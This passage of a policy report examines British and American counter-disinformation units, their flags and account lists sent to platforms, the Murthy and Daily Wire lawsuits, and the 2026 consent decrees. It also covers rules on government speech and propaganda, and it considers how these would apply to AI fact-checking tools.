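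Ministers maintained that the unit never monitored individuals or political debate. DSIT, the science and technology department, told MPs that the material it reviewed might incidentally include names and social media handles. Both accounts can be largely true, because the unit searched for keywords, and a search for claims about vaccines will find sceptical MPs and researchers as well as people who believe vaccine misinformation. But the denial about political debate fails, because the critics' remarks stayed in the reports after someone had read them.

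Logging a post does not remove it, and most of these people did not know their posts had been logged until they asked. The harm is that officials read lawful criticism under the heading of disinformation, which may affect how they treat the critic. Critics who find out may also post more cautiously.

### The 77th Brigade

The British Army's 77th Brigade, which specialises in information warfare, also took part. At the start of the pandemic, its soldiers compiled daily reports for the Cabinet Office. Big Brother Watch's *RELEASED* (2023) reproduces reports from 27 and 28 March 2020, along with four requests for military help for the Counter Disinformation Unit. The soldiers were supposed to report on hostile state propaganda but also tracked MPs and the mainstream press. In the requests, officials acknowledged that the work could look like "spying" or "psyops", and approved it anyway. Royal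 Air Force analysts also helped.

A former member of the brigade told Big Brother Watch that soldiers had analysed how the British public felt about the government's handling of the pandemic. They collected tweets about topics such as ventilator supplies and fears of blood clots. The Ministry of Defence has always said that the brigade never took "any kind of action against British citizens". If action means sending messages to people or interfering with their accounts, nothing in the released papers contradicts the ministry. But senior officers had also given the impression that the work would not involve the British public, and the surviving reports include British citizens' tweets, which supports the whistleblower's account that it did. How often this happened is unknown because the government no longer holds months of the correspondence. The military support was a temporary pandemic arrangement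 and has ended.

### Flags to platforms

A flag can do more harm than an entry in a file because it can lead to a post's removal. The fullest official description of the procedure is in *Witness Statement of Emran Mian* (Mian, 2025). Mian, the department's most senior civil servant, told the Covid-19 inquiry that a second, more experienced or more senior colleague reviewed every recommendation to flag a post, and that a senior civil servant decided borderline cases. X, YouTube, Meta and TikTok had made the unit a "trusted flagger", which gave its referrals priority. The unit's ban on referring posts by politicians and journalists did not cover academics or ordinary citizens.

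The number of flags remained secret until the Information Commissioner, who enforces freedom-of-information law, ordered the department to release it. Big Brother Watch's *Britain's Free Speech Problem* (2026) gives the full series:

| Year | Posts flagged to platforms |
|---|---|
| 2020 | 779 |
| 2021 | 785 |
| 2022 | 363 |
| 2023 | 35 |
| 2024 | 180 |
| 2025 | 49 |

Big Brother Watch has publicised a 95% fall in flags, from 785 in 2021 to 35 in 2023, and credits its own campaign. However, its report came out in January 2023, and flags had already halved in 2022 as the pandemic became less urgent. The group replies that officials knew of its investigation by then. Both causes probably contributed, though the figures don't show how much each mattered. Flags rose in 2024, a year with a general election and serious riots, which suggests that events drive the numbers at least as much as criticism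 does. The group's 2026 report lists as a key finding that flags are "rising again", but its own figure for 2025 contradicts this.

Big Brother Watch has cited a removal rate of about 90% for posts that the unit flagged during the pandemic. It also obtained figures from Twitter showing that only 42% of the unit's reports to the company concerned posts that broke its rules. The 42% suggests poor judgement by officials, who were supposed to flag only posts that broke a platform's rules. The 90% could mean that the unit chose well or that platforms deferred to a government. Neither figure measures how many of the posts were true. DSIT's *Social Media* (2025), a written answer to a question about the current removal rate, says that platforms decide whether to remove posts.

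The UK government says that more than 95% of the flags made after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine concerned state-backed disinformation, such as Russian embassy posts denying the Bucha massacre. Critics have produced no documents that contradict this. However, most of the flags in the table came before the invasion, when the main subject was Covid-19.

The Rapid Response Unit did contact social media companies, although the government claimed it never had. On 10 April 2020 a member of the unit emailed Facebook to ask it to "urgently" delete a post in which a courier wrote that he would be delivering Covid-19 tests the next morning. The Cabinet Office released records of at least six such requests from that month. The courier's post was hardly disinformation, though officials may have feared for the delivery's security.

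Counting flags also misses some of the unit's influence. Mian called its wider contact with platforms more significant than its referrals, because officials encouraged companies to change their rules and promote official sources. In August 2024, during the riots that followed the murder of three girls in Southport, an official wrote to TikTok about "concerning narratives" of two-tier policing, the belief that police treat some groups more harshly than others. In other emails, officials asked what the company had done about such material. A parliamentary committee later found no evidence of two-tier policing, but people are entitled to hold a mistaken opinion about the police.

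### Account lists sent to Twitter

The Global Engagement Center sent platforms lists of accounts, some very long. The lists became public after Elon Musk bought Twitter and let selected journalists read its internal emails. One of the journalists, Matt Taibbi, published the material on the centre in March 2023 in the Twitter Files installment *New Knowledge, the Global Engagement Center, and State-Sponsored Blacklists*.

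The most contentious list dates from May 2020, when the centre announced that it had found a network of fake accounts spreading Chinese propaganda about the coronavirus. It sent Twitter about 5,500 names. According to the accompanying note, which Taibbi quoted in *Twitter Files*, the centre found the accounts suspicious because they followed two or more of 36 Chinese diplomatic accounts and many were new. Yoel Roth, Twitter's head of trust and safety, called the list "a total crock". Journalists and foreign officials follow Chinese diplomats as part of their job, so the list included Western government accounts and at least three CNN employees.

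Twitter publicly disputed the finding at the time, telling CNN that many of the accounts belonged to governments, non-governmental organisations and journalists, and that some had posted against Chinese positions (*Twitter disputes State Department claims China coordinated coronavirus disinformation accounts*). The State Department replied that the list was a small sample of nearly 250,000 accounts, and that any sample would contain some authentic ones. The centre's head, Lea Gabrielle, cited other signs, such as activity during Beijing business hours. A sample with some authentic accounts can support a general claim about a network, but the department's reply doesn't address the problem that a platform acting on the list would have suspended those accounts along with the rest.

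The centre's general claim about China had some basis. A month later, Twitter itself removed 23,750 accounts that it tied to China, according to *Twitter removes more than 32,000 propaganda accounts* (Sebenius, 2020). It is unclear how many of those accounts were on the centre's list.

Other lists had similar faults. The centre asked Twitter to review 499 accounts as foreign disinformation, partly because their owners used the messaging app Signal or had posted a particular hashtag about Iran and Joe Biden. In June 2021 the Digital Forensic Research Lab, a think-tank project that the centre funded, sent Twitter about 40,000 accounts that it suspected belonged to paid workers or volunteers for India's ruling party. Roth checked some and replied that "virtually all appear to be real people". Real people could still have been volunteers for the party, but the list contained many Americans, and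 several told Taibbi that they had no connection with India. Graham Brookie, the lab's director, said that it had never published the list because it lacked confidence in the findings, and that its grants from the centre covered only work abroad. NewsGuard and the Global Disinformation Index, whose work later drew lawsuits, rated whole news outlets rather than individual accounts.

Twitter's staff were informed judges, but they had interests of their own. Roth considered the centre political and thought it was trying to push its way into the companies' regular meetings with the FBI. Another employee, Aaron Rodericks, wrote that the centre had doubled its budget by overstating threats. Roth also said that nobody could reliably identify Russian operations from Twitter's public data, which, if true, means that outsiders could not check Twitter's verdicts either. Still, Taibbi conceded that the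 centre passed on some good information, and Twitter Files' *Twitter and the FBI "Belly Button"* records that Twitter banned at least two accounts after the centre linked them to Russia.

### Why accurate detectors mostly flag the wrong people

The centre's list shows how investigators looking for something rare can wrongly flag many innocent people who also meet their test. This can happen even with a good test, because innocent people far outnumber the real cases.

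Suppose a detector scans a million posts, of which 10,000 (1%) come from a hostile operation, and it classifies 95% of both hostile and genuine posts correctly. It flags 9,500 of the hostile posts, but it also flags 49,500 of the 990,000 genuine ones. Only 16% of its 59,000 flags are correct.

The general formula comes from Bayes' theorem. If *p* is the share of posts that are hostile, *s* the share of hostile posts that the detector catches, and *f* the share of genuine posts that it wrongly flags, then

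share of flags that are right = *ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

How often a detector's flags are right depends heavily on the base rate, which is the share of posts that are hostile. If 10% of the posts were hostile, the same detector would be right in 68% of its flags, and if half were hostile, in 95%. This is why a unit's methods can work well on a Russian state broadcaster and badly on the general public. At a base rate of 1%, a detector that still caught 95% of hostile posts would have to clear 99.95% of the genuine ones for 95% of its flags to be right.

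If a human reviewer, also right 95% of the time, independently checked all 59,000 flags, 9,025 correct and 2,475 wrong ones would remain, raising the share that are right to 78%. But reviewers are rarely independent, because they usually see the first verdict and its reasons. The British unit's second reviewer, for example, checked a colleague's recommendation.

The British unit's staff chose a few hundred posts a year by hand, from searches on subjects where they expected trouble. This raises the base rate, so the example does not estimate how the unit performed. The arithmetic matters more as governments automate the search. The renamed British team has been developing a monitoring platform with the AI company Faculty under a £2.3 million contract, and the government could repurpose the platform for "any priority area", according to papers that Big Brother Watch obtained.

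An AI assistant would face the same problem when people asked it whether an article was true. If one article in a hundred were fabricated and the assistant were right 95% of the time, about five out of six of its "false" verdicts would be wrong. Unlike a chatbot's ordinary mistakes, these would harm publishers who had done nothing wrong.

### Errors without error rates

The disclosed documents can't show how often the units wrongly flagged or labelled speech. Measuring that would require someone outside the units to judge all their decisions, or a random sample of them. The documents are not a random sample, partly because campaigners don't publicise correct flags. Most of the people who sent subject access requests were prominent critics of the government, and they received only records about themselves. The journalists who published Twitter's emails chose which ones to print, and Taibbi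 noted that a third party had prepared the material and might have left some out.

Published cases can also understate the error rate, because some mistakes never come to light. The Dutch publishers had the means to fight, but a blogger listed in a language that few officials read might never find out. Big Brother Watch sent at least 20 freedom-of-information requests about the Counter Disinformation Unit, and the government refused 19 of them outright. The real error rate could be well below or well above what the published cases suggest.

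One email to a social media company is enough to disprove a government's claim that a unit never contacted such companies, but checking a claim about what a unit mostly did requires a sample. Anyone could draw one from EUvsDisinfo's database, which is public. If independent reviewers who read the original languages checked 300 random entries and found no errors, they could be about 95% confident that the true error rate was below 1%. That would support Stollmeyer's claim much better than the absence of further complaints does.

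No outsider can do the same for the British unit. Big Brother Watch knows of only one public report from the unit or its contractors. It concerns a prank call that two Russian comedians made in 2024 to David Cameron, then foreign secretary. The contractor found no sign that the recording had been manipulated, and the call had really happened, so it is unclear why a disinformation team needed a report on it. The department blacked out most of the text, citing national security, and the Information Commissioner's Office upheld the redactions in 2025. Big Brother Watch has appealed.

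The unit has also largely stopped recording names and usernames in its reports. This protects privacy, but subject access requests now seldom turn anything up as a result. Big Brother Watch's *Government's secret counter-disinformation policies revealed* (2024) describes the legal consequence. The group's lawyers advised that a court challenge to the unit's policy had almost no chance without a person who could prove that the unit had affected them.

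## The American court cases and settlements

Like Big Brother Watch, American critics of counter-disinformation work had to show that the government had probably harmed them before a court would hear their complaint. They got further than the British campaigners because American judges ordered agencies to hand over internal emails, but no court made a final ruling on whether officials had broken the law. The two main cases ended in consent decrees in spring 2026, after a new president who agreed with the plaintiffs took charge of the agencies they were suing.

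### Persuasion, coercion and standing

The First Amendment restricts the government, not private companies, so it does not stop a social media platform from deleting posts. Officials may tell a platform that a post is false and ask it to reconsider, but they break the law if they use state power to force its removal.

The Supreme Court distinguished voluntary compliance from compliance under threat in *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), a case about a state commission that blacklisted publications. The commission could not punish anyone itself, but the Court held that a business had not complied voluntarily because it reasonably understood the commission's notices as threats.

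The leading modern case is *National Rifle Association of America v. Vullo* (2024), which the U.S. Supreme Court decided unanimously. Maria Vullo ran New York's financial regulator, which could investigate and fine insurers. The NRA, a gun-rights group, alleged that Vullo met executives of the insurer Lloyd's in February 2018 and offered to overlook unrelated violations if Lloyd's stopped insuring gun groups. Two months later she sent insurers and banks letters encouraging them to review the risks of dealing with the NRA. The justices held that these allegations, if true, described a violation of the First Amendment. A plaintiff must describe conduct that, in context, people could reasonably take as a threat of government action meant to punish or suppress speech. An offer of leniency can also qualify.

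According to the Congressional Research Service, several appeals courts weigh four things: the official's wording and tone, whether the official has power over the recipient, whether the recipient took the message as a threat, and whether the message mentioned consequences. Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote separately that these are only "guideposts", SCOTUSblog reported. An official can still criticise speech "forcefully in the hopes of persuading others to follow her lead", Justice Sonia Sotomayor wrote, as quoted in JURIST's *SCOTUS unanimously backs NRA on First Amendment ruling* (2024).

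The NRA never had to prove its account. The appeals court had also held that Vullo was immune from damages because the law had been unclear, and the Supreme Court did not review that ruling. The appeals court dismissed the suit in 2025, according to *National Rifle Association of America v. Vullo* on Kris Yotam's wiki.

The NRA knew who had cut ties with it and why, but people often don't know who caused their posts to disappear or why. This makes it hard for them to establish standing, the right to bring a case in federal court. A plaintiff needs a concrete injury that is traceable to the defendant and that a court order would probably remedy. Tracing a deleted post to the government can be hard because the platform may have been applying its own rules. A plaintiff who wants an injunction, an order controlling future conduct, must also show that the injury is likely to happen again.

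The burden of proof grows as a case proceeds. When a defendant asks a judge to dismiss a case, the judge generally takes the facts in the complaint as true, and the plaintiffs in Daily Wire v. State Department passed this test. A plaintiff who wants a preliminary injunction, which binds the defendant before any trial, has to show with evidence that standing is likely. The plaintiffs in Murthy v. Missouri failed to do so.

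### Murthy v. Missouri

Missouri and Louisiana sued dozens of federal officials and agencies in May 2022, alleging that they had pressured platforms to suppress posts about Covid-19 and elections. Five social media users joined the suit. Three were doctors who had questioned pandemic policy. The others were Jim Hoft, who owns the news website The Gateway Pundit, and Jill Hines, who helped run a Louisiana group opposed to mask and vaccine mandates.

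After extensive disclosure of documents, the district judge, Terry Doughty, issued a preliminary injunction on 4 July 2023. It covered the White House, the Surgeon General's office, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the FBI, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases and the State Department, which housed the Global Engagement Center. It barred them from "urging, encouraging, pressuring, or inducing in any manner" the removal of protected speech. Read literally, the order banned persuasion as well as coercion.

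The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Louisiana, narrowed the order that autumn. It removed the State Department and the infectious disease institute, and limited the ban to coercing platforms or "significantly" encouraging them. It defined significant encouragement as taking active and meaningful control of platforms' decisions. The judges thought that the White House, the Surgeon General's office and the FBI had probably both coerced and significantly encouraged platforms, and that the CDC and CISA had probably significantly encouraged them without coercing them. The order still protected every social media user.

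The Supreme Court suspended the injunction and then, on 26 June 2024, reversed it by six votes to three. Justice Amy Coney Barrett's majority opinion in *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024) held that no plaintiff had shown standing, so the Court did not decide whether officials had broken the law. For standing, a plaintiff had to show that a particular official had pressed a particular platform about a particular topic before that platform restricted the plaintiff's posts on that topic.

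Platforms had often acted before the government contact that was blamed for their decisions. Facebook announced stricter Covid-19 rules in early February 2021, before White House officials began contacting the company, and had started to limit the reach of Hines's pages the previous October. Twitter suppressed a post about Hunter Biden under its rule against intimate images shared without consent, although Hoft complained that it had done so because of FBI warnings about hacked material. Hoft's brother, not Hoft, had posted it. Platforms had also told the White House several times that posts it disliked did not break their rules.

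Barrett added that many of the district court's findings appeared "clearly erroneous". For example, Judge Doughty had written that Twitter set up a process for handling "censorship requests" from the White House, but the record showed Twitter telling an official how to report accounts like one impersonating President Biden's granddaughter.

Hines had the strongest case, with one or two plausible links between official contacts and restrictions on her pages. She still lost because she could not show likely future harm. Officials' contacts with the platforms had dwindled by the time she joined the suit in August 2022, and Facebook could have kept its rules even if the court had ruled against the officials. The majority also rejected the argument that people can sue over losing the chance to read someone else's posts, because that would let almost any user sue.

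Justice Samuel Alito, joined by Justices Clarence Thomas and Neil Gorsuch, thought the evidence about Hines, Facebook and the White House was enough to give Hines standing to sue. In spring 2021 a White House official, angry that Facebook had left up a video questioning a vaccine, wrote that "last time we did this dance, it ended in an insurrection". A colleague told the company that the White House was considering its options. The press secretary, asked about Facebook, called on platforms to stop amplifying untrustworthy content and mentioned the president's support for antitrust enforcement. Facebook then demoted a wider range of vaccine posts. It had also removed posts suggesting that the virus came from a laboratory, and an executive later said it did so under pressure from the administration and others.

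This is the strongest public evidence of coercion in any of the American cases, and the majority accepted that officials had played a part in some moderation decisions. The evidence doesn't contradict Barrett's finding that the plaintiffs could not connect the pressure to their own posts. But Alito warned that a sophisticated enough coercive campaign could now escape the courts. Requiring that connection does make some pressure hard to challenge, because officials who press a company to change its policies, without naming anyone, can affect many people and leave each of them with a weak case. A government that wants outsiders to be able to check such pressure has to disclose its contacts with platforms, because lawsuits will seldom reveal them.

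### The decree of March 2026

The case returned to Judge Doughty, who let the plaintiffs keep trying to prove standing and seek more documents. That work stopped after President Trump returned to office in January 2025 and signed an executive order accusing the previous administration of having "trampled free speech rights". Two of the doctors, Jay Bhattacharya and Martin Kulldorff, left the case because they had joined the government, Bhattacharya as head of the National Institutes of Health and Kulldorff in a post at the health department.

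The remaining parties signed a settlement, the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Louisiana's *Consent Decree*, on 23 March 2026. Judge Doughty approved it, according to Particle News' *Judge Approves 10-Year Decree Curbing Federal Pressure on Social Media*. The ten-year decree binds the Surgeon General, the CDC and CISA, but not the White House or the FBI, which the Fifth Circuit had thought guilty of coercion.

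Under the decree, the three agencies may not threaten a platform with legal, regulatory or economic punishment to make it remove or reduce protected speech. They also may not "unilaterally direct or veto" its moderation decisions. The decree covers only Facebook, Instagram, X, LinkedIn and YouTube, and only speech by Hines, Hoft, the remaining doctor, Aaron Kheriaty, and officials and agencies of the two states acting in their official roles. Other people still have their First Amendment rights but can't enforce the decree.

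Under the decree, agencies can still give platforms information to use as they wish, and can say publicly that a post is wrong, provided they attach no threat. If an agency breaks the decree, the plaintiffs must give it at least fifteen business days to fix the breach before going to court, and the judge can then only order it to withdraw the offending statement and declare it void. These terms are much weaker than those of either injunction, both of which also restricted encouragement.

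### Daily Wire v. State Department

The second case concerned the Global Engagement Center. In December 2023 the state of Texas and two conservative news outlets, The Daily Wire and The Federalist, sued the State Department. They objected to the centre's support for two organisations that rate news outlets, and did not allege that officials had pressured platforms. NewsGuard scores sites for reliability, and the Global Disinformation Index (GDI) scores their "disinformation risk" so that advertisers can avoid the risky ones. Both had rated the two outlets badly.

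The allegations appear in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Texas' *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2024). The centre had paid a contractor to run Disinfo Cloud, an online catalogue of tools against propaganda. The catalogue listed both organisations and had more than 2,000 users in companies, universities and civil society. The centre had also encouraged American technology companies to use it. In 2020 NewsGuard won $25,000 as one of three winners of a State Department contest on Covid-19 misinformation, and in 2021 the centre funded a contest that awarded GDI $100,000. The plaintiffs argued that this money and publicity made the government responsible for ratings that lost them readers and advertising.

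*What the Murthy v. Missouri and Daily Wire Consent Decrees Do—and Don't—Establish* (DiResta, 2026) reported that the government's lawyers told the court the centre had "never funded, promoted, nor encouraged the use of technologies" aimed at the plaintiffs or other Americans. The lawyers also denied that the government had any "unlawful censorship scheme", according to The Daily Wire's *State Department Will Shutter Propaganda Agency Tied To Domestic Disinformation Censorship*. NewsGuard said that no State Department money had paid for its ratings of American outlets. The plaintiffs replied that the centre had still advertised those ratings.

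The claim about GDI looks stronger than the one about NewsGuard. According to the complaint, GDI won its prize by pitching a technology that scored outlets' risk and explaining that it wanted to steer advertising money away from those it scored badly. If so, the centre rewarded the kind of product that had hurt the plaintiffs. But the plaintiffs would still have had to prove that the $100,000 caused advertisers to leave.

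They had a second argument that did not depend on free speech. Congress had allowed the centre to spend its funds only on countering foreign propaganda that threatened national security. If it had paid for tools aimed at American outlets, it would have exceeded its powers even without coercing anyone. After a 14-month investigation, the House Committee on Small Business (2024) concluded that the centre had circumvented its international mandate in this way. But the committee is made up of politicians, and the government could not contest its findings before a judge.

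On 7 May 2024 Judge Jeremy Kernodle dismissed one of the five claims, because the plaintiffs had not identified a final agency decision he could review. He refused to dismiss the other four, holding that the plaintiffs had described an injury they could sue over. Texas, for example, has a law against platforms censoring viewpoints, and it alleged that platforms would predictably break that law if the centre promoted censorship tools to them. Kernodle agreed, in a passage that Legal Reader quotes. He postponed ruling on the government's challenge to the facts behind Texas's claim.

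After Murthy, the government again asked the judge to dismiss the case. The New Civil Liberties Alliance's *Plaintiffs' Response in Opposition to Defendants' Rule 12(h)(3) Motion to Dismiss* (2024) argued that the Murthy plaintiffs had failed at a later stage, where the burden is higher, and had blamed the government for platforms' decisions, whereas the plaintiffs in this case blamed it for what it had itself paid for and promoted. Both points are sound, but the ratings still affected the outlets' income through advertisers, who make their own decisions, so the problem that defeated the Murthy plaintiffs would probably have arisen again when these plaintiffs had to produce evidence.

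The centre closed in December 2024, and New Civil Liberties Alliance (2025) announced that the court had paused the suit while its lawyers continued collecting documents. They settled with the new administration at the end of March 2026.

### The decree of April 2026

Judge Kernodle of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Texas signed the *Consent Decree* (2026) on 8 April. It binds the State Department and its employees, contractors and agents until 31 January 2036, which covers all of the next presidential term and the first three years of the one after.

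The State Department may not use electronic tools to "knowingly or intentionally suppress, censor, demonetize, or downgrade" the protected speech of Americans or domestic media outlets, or ask others to do so. It may not fund, promote or help to develop fact-checking, credibility-rating, counter-propaganda or media literacy tools if their makers market them for any of those purposes or for fact-checking such speech, or if the department intends anyone to use them in those ways. Nor may it feature these tools on its website, circulate its assessments of them, or work with foreign governments or non-governmental organisations for the same purposes. The department also had to try to have the Disinfo Cloud account on X and some training videos taken down.

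The exceptions preserve much of the centre's foreign work. Officials can still criticise speech and encourage restraint. The department can use tools internally against foreign threats and work with other governments on them. It can also recommend tools that help people, including Americans, learn whether content from foreign governments is authentic or false. A foreign actor does not count as a domestic outlet even if it operates inside the United States, so a Russian state broadcaster's Washington bureau would not be protected.

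Grants for tools against foreign threats remain legal, but their written terms must forbid recipients to use the grant to suppress or fact-check Americans' speech, and must require reasonable efforts to avoid doing so by accident. The decree suggests geofencing, which restricts a tool to users in certain places. Recipients also may not sell or provide a tool the department paid for if they market or intend it for use against Americans' speech, except for law enforcement.

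The State Department had thirty days to notify all staff, contractors and grantees. It must train them in 2030 and 2035, publish the spending data that federal law already requires, and send The Daily Wire and The Federalist a signed letter every year confirming that it has complied. The Daily Wire called the two outlets "compliance monitors" in *State Dept Reaches Censorship Settlement With Daily Wire*, but the decree gives them no right to inspect the department's files. They can complain, receive the results of an internal investigation and, if they aren't satisfied, go to court. The steps before a court motion can take 120 business days, about five and a half months.

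### Rival readings, and what no court decided

The two sides have described these settlements very differently. The Justice Department called the Daily Wire agreement the "righting" of a historic wrong and said it would prevent "the unlawful practices at issue" from recurring. *Schmitt Celebrates Historic First Amendment Victory in Landmark Missouri V. Biden Case* (2026), from Senator Eric Schmitt's office, announced that the Missouri settlement "concludes" that the government censored Americans. Schmitt had brought that case as Missouri's attorney general.

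The senator's claim is wrong. A clause in the Missouri decree bars anyone from treating it as evidence or as an admission of any allegation. The Daily Wire decree has no such clause, but it does not admit unlawful conduct either. It does accept that the outlets' articles on Covid-19, elections and other subjects were constitutionally protected, which The Federalist presented as a government acknowledgement. The concession is modest because American law protects most false statements too. It also does not settle whether anyone in government suppressed the articles.

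DiResta, who studies online manipulation at Georgetown University, argues that both decrees are bargains between parties who wanted the same result. Defendants normally settle to avoid the risk of losing, but the Justice Department had reason to welcome the plaintiffs' claims because the president had already made them in an executive order. Two Murthy plaintiffs also joined the government, which supports this reading.

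DiResta has a stake in the dispute because she worked at the Stanford Internet Observatory, a research group on online misinformation that was sued over similar censorship claims. The texts support her main point, but she sometimes goes further than they do. She writes that the Supreme Court held the plaintiffs could not show the agencies had ever tried to do what the Missouri decree forbids. But the Court actually held that the plaintiffs had not tied the agencies' contacts to their own injuries, and it did not rule on whether any agency had made threats.

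A third settlement shows why the distinction matters. In May 2026 the Justice Department paid $150,000 to Alex Berenson, a critic of Covid-19 vaccines whom Twitter had banned in 2021, although a judge had already dismissed his claims against the federal officials. DiResta (2026), in *Settlements-as-Spin*, concedes that his evidence was fuller than any in Murthy. White House officials had named Berenson and asked Twitter why he was still on the site. Twitter answered that he had broken no rules and banned him only months later, soon after a complaint from a Pfizer board member who no longer worked for the government. The cause of the ban therefore remained in doubt, even though officials had directly pressured Twitter about a named person.

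No court has issued a final ruling on whether any federal official unconstitutionally coerced a platform during the pandemic. Two courts thought it likely, but the Supreme Court reversed them and the parties settled before a trial. The justices also declined to say whether strong encouragement without a threat can make the government responsible for a platform's decisions, as the Fifth Circuit had held. In the Daily Wire case, no judge ruled on whether the centre had exceeded its powers, whether prizes and publicity made it responsible for the ratings, or whether those ratings had cost the outlets any money. The plaintiffs may still publish evidence on some of these questions. Their lead lawyer wrote in The Federalist that they could release a few dozen documents, but that the department had withheld hundreds more.

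### Where the decrees would reach an AI system

The Missouri decree would hardly affect how agencies use AI. A CDC chatbot could tell users that a post by Hines was wrong, and a CDC program could report all her posts to Facebook, as long as nobody attached a threat. The decree limits the kind of pressure agencies can apply but not the number of reports they can make.

The Daily Wire decree matters more because it regulates tools, though only the State Department's. If the department ran its own assistant and an American asked whether a Federalist article was true, the decree would probably let the assistant answer that it was false. The clause on the department's own use of tools doesn't mention fact-checking, and the decree's definition of fact-checking excludes the government's own speech. But the department would have to argue that text generated by a supplier's model counts as its own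 speech, a question no court considered in either case.

An assistant that searches the news is riskier because it could be "downgrading" American outlets if it regularly ranked them lower or left them out of its answers. The ban covers only knowing or intentional acts, so a bias that nobody had noticed would not breach it. But if officials saw test results showing the bias and kept the system running, the plaintiffs could argue that the department was acting knowingly.

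The rules are stricter when a grantee builds the system. The department could not pay for an AI fact-checker that its maker marketed for checking American news. It could fund one aimed at Russian propaganda under the written terms described above. Geofencing would not fully keep such a tool from labeling American news, because one available only in Moldova could still label a Federalist article that a Moldovan user had shared. A general-purpose chatbot is probably safe to fund if neither its maker nor the department intends it for use against Americans' speech.

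The two outlets have an extra protection that does not depend on intent. The department may not feature on its website any tool that has "the effect of" fact-checking or downgrading their speech. Almost any current chatbot will criticise a Daily Wire article if asked, so on a literal reading the department could breach the decree by recommending a commercial chatbot on its site.

Much would depend on how a judge read the badly drafted definition of fact-checking. It "includes, i.e.," tools that discredit statements because of political opinion, missing context, omitted dissenting views or journalistic method. "Includes" suggests an open list, but "i.e." suggests a complete one. If the list is complete, the definition might not cover a tool that checked only whether a quotation or a number was correct, but it would cover one that added "this lacks context". Language models do both kinds of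 checking, often in the same answer.

If new technology makes the decree's terms interfere with the department's lawful work, the parties can ask the judge to amend them, and the department can ask alone if the plaintiffs refuse. Any amendment must keep to the decree's original purpose.

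## Rules that bind a government's own messages

The First Amendment and both American consent decrees leave officials free to criticise other people's speech on the government's behalf. A government that only talks, however one-sidedly, doesn't stop anyone else from talking, so a citizen who hates the message usually has no free-speech claim against it. The limits on official messages come from spending law, civil service rules and, in Europe, the regulation of AI. Most of these rules deal with whether the audience knows who is speaking, and hardly any deal with whether the message is true.

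### The government speech doctrine

Under the government speech doctrine, American courts allow the state to take sides when it speaks for itself. In *Pleasant Grove City v. Summum* (2009), the Supreme Court held that a Utah city could keep a Ten Commandments monument in its park while refusing one from a small religious group, because permanent monuments there were the city's own expression. The practical case for the doctrine is strong. A health department could hardly campaign against smoking if it had to give tobacco companies equal room to reply, and voters who dislike what a government says can vote it out.

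That remedy depends on voters knowing who is speaking, which the Court has not always required. *Johanns v. Livestock Marketing Association* (2005) concerned beef adverts that cattle producers funded through a compulsory levy. Many carried the credit "America's Beef Producers" and did not mention the government. The majority still treated the adverts as government speech, because the Agriculture Department had set the overall message and had the final say over every word. Justice David Souter dissented, arguing that the government should not enjoy the doctrine's protection while hiding its authorship, since people cannot hold it to account for a message they think came from someone else.

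In other cases, courts have had to decide whether the government was speaking at all. In *Shurtleff v. Boston* (2022), the city had let private groups raise flags outside its city hall hundreds of times, without reviewing them, before it refused a Christian flag. The Supreme Court considered the history of that kind of expression, who the public would think was speaking, and how far officials had shaped the message. Boston lost because it had exercised so little control that the flags were not its own speech.

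A government AI assistant only partly meets this test. The public would assume the government was speaking, because the chatbot is on an official site. But nobody approves each answer the way the Agriculture Department approved each advert, and a private supplier trained the model. A court would probably still attribute the answers to the agency, because the agency chose the system, instructed it and put its name on it. The doctrine's outer limits would apply to software as much as to a press officer. The state may not promote a religion or, as in the jawboning cases, threaten a speaker.

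### The American ban on propaganda

The rule that most restricts federal messages is a limit on spending. Every year since 1951, Congress has forbidden agencies to spend funds on unauthorised "publicity or propaganda" within the United States. The current version also covers indirect spending and private contractors, according to *There Are No Federal Funds for Propaganda* (2026), a guide by the advocacy group Protect Democracy. Congress has never defined "publicity or propaganda", but the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, has interpreted it to cover purely partisan material, messages that glorify an agency or its officials, and covert propaganda.

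Covert propaganda became a scandal when government offices commissioned finished news stories, with hired "reporters" and suggested introductions for the presenter, and local television stations broadcast them as journalism. One set promoted the administration's Medicare policy and another its anti-drug work. In the anti-drug case, GAO examined eight video releases and found such stories in seven. It then warned all agency heads, in a short letter titled *Prepackaged News Stories* (2005), that telling the station where a story came from was not enough, because the viewers were the audience. Even an accurate, unobjectionable story breaks the rule if viewers can't tell that the government made it.

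The same year, GAO ruled against the Education Department for hiring the commentator Armstrong Williams to promote its policies without making sure his audience knew about the arrangement. Williams believed in the education law he praised, but that did not change the ruling.

The leading ruling on social media is GAO's *Environmental Protection Agency--Application of Publicity or Propaganda and Anti-Lobbying Provisions* (2015). The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) was promoting a contested rule that defined which streams and wetlands federal law protects. It used Thunderclap, a service that posted one message from many people's accounts at the same time. The agency wrote the message, which began "Clean water is important to me. I support EPA's efforts", and openly recruited supporters to share it. In September 2014 the message appeared on 980 accounts, with a potential audience of about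 1.8 million.

The EPA argued that it had hidden nothing, since its name was on the campaign page and the message mentioned the agency and linked to its site. GAO replied that only the supporters had seen the campaign page. Their friends saw a message that referred to the EPA in the third person and looked like the supporter's own opinion. GAO concluded that the agency had used its supporters as conduits and had broken the ban.

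GAO cleared a second EPA campaign, #DitchtheMyth, which offered the public ready-made tweets rebutting what the agency considered false claims about the rule. Each tweet ended with the handle @EPAWater. An American agency may therefore call its critics' claims myths and enlist citizens to spread the rebuttal, as long as each message names the agency. GAO also cleared EPA of self-promotion for praising its rule at length, because GAO gives agencies wide discretion to explain and defend their policies.

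GAO also found that the EPA had broken a separate ban on urging the public to lobby Congress. An EPA blog post linked to two environmental groups' pages, which urged readers to write to Congress while bills against the agency's rule were pending. GAO held that the agency had made those appeals its own by choosing the links, and added that a linked page can change after the link goes up. A chatbot that picks its own sources could produce such links daily without any official seeing them.

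An agency takes less legal risk when it gives supporters arguments than when it writes their messages. In 2009 GAO found no violation when the Defense Department gave talking points, meetings and travel to retired officers who appeared as television analysts, because the department had not engaged them to deliver a particular message. An AI system that wrote a different post for each supporter would fall between that case and Thunderclap, because supporters could edit the posts but their readers would not know that the agency had written them.

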